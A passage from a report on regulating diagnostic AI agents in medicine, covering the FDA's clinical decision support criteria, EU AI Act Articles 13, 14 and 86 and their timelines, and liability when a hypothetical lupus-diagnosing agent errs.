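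Software for time-critical decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion. The FDA reasons that people rely too heavily on automated advice when they have no time to consider anything else. A work-up for chronic anemia would usually allow enough time, but a sepsis alarm would not. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical. It also describes the guidance as silent on AI, which is nearly true, though the guidance does mention AI as one of the approaches that developers should describe to users.

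A product that fails a criterion can still be legal, but it counts as a device, so the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. That may be the better outcome for an agent that names diseases, because a clinician who reviews one pathway at a time can't tell how often the agent is wrong.

### Explanation under the EU AI Act

The European Union has a similar concern. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a page that introduces the law, says that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. The Act puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the May 2026 political agreement on amending the Act keeps medical devices with AI in this group. Diagnostic software generally counts as a medical device in the EU, and most of it also meets the other condition for being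 high-risk by this route, which is that an outside body must check it.

These duties have not started yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems that Annex III of the Act lists by purpose. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms both dates, which replace the original general date of 2 August 2026.

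Once it applies, Article 13 will require a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The users are the hospital or clinician, not the patient. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known limitations and, where relevant, its performance for particular groups. Article 14, once it applies, will require that people can oversee the system, which includes being aware of the risk of overreliance and being able to disregard or override the output.

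A pathway would help with both articles. It shows the clinician which results the agent had, and an agent that pauses before each test is easy to override. But a list of tests doesn't show how accurate the agent is or which groups it performs badly for, so it could not by itself satisfy Article 13.

Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that involve AI systems listed in Annex III. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. A diagnostic pathway seems well suited to providing this. Annex III includes software for triaging emergency patients, but not diagnostic software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. A patient whom the lupus agent misdiagnosed would therefore have no right to an explanation under Article 86, although other laws might provide one.

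Developers cannot yet know exactly how much transparency the Act requires. A system that follows official European standards is presumed to comply, but according to the European Parliament's timeline, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by October 2026.

The rules could also change before 2028. MedTech Europe complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI won an exemption but medical devices did not. The industry group wanted the requirements for medical AI handled through the existing medical device laws, which are now under revision. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee has largely kept the Commission's original proposal. In September 2026, Germany's association of technical inspection bodies warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that this reform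 could take medical devices out of the AI Act after all.

### Who answers for harm

Suppose a doctor accepts the lupus agent's two-test diagnosis, and the patient spends a year on drugs that suppress the immune system before another doctor discovers that the diagnosis was wrong. Courts would usually begin with the treating doctor and ask whether a reasonably careful colleague would have done the same. Following a recognized guideline helps the doctor's defense, though it doesn't guarantee it, and following a learned pathway would help much less because no professional body has endorsed it.

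The FDA's fourth criterion may add to the doctor's burden. Software is exempt from regulation on the understanding that clinicians rely mainly on their own judgment, so a doctor who blames the software would be admitting to having used it in a way its makers did not intend. But doctors often follow wrong advice even when they can see the reasons for it, so a rule that leaves them responsible for catching errors gives patients limited protection.

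The hospital may share the blame if it installed an agent that was never tested on patients like its own, or if it ignored warnings from its staff. The developer's liability depends on the country. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. US courts have heard few cases about diagnostic AI, and it is less clear how they would apply product liability law to software.

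In any of these disputes, a complete pathway would be valuable evidence. It would show that the agent stopped after two antibody tests, which results the doctor had when accepting the diagnosis, and whether anyone had overruled an earlier request. For this purpose, the record must be accurate and the hospital must have kept it, along with the exact version of the agent that was running that day, but the record doesn't have to explain the agent's reasoning.
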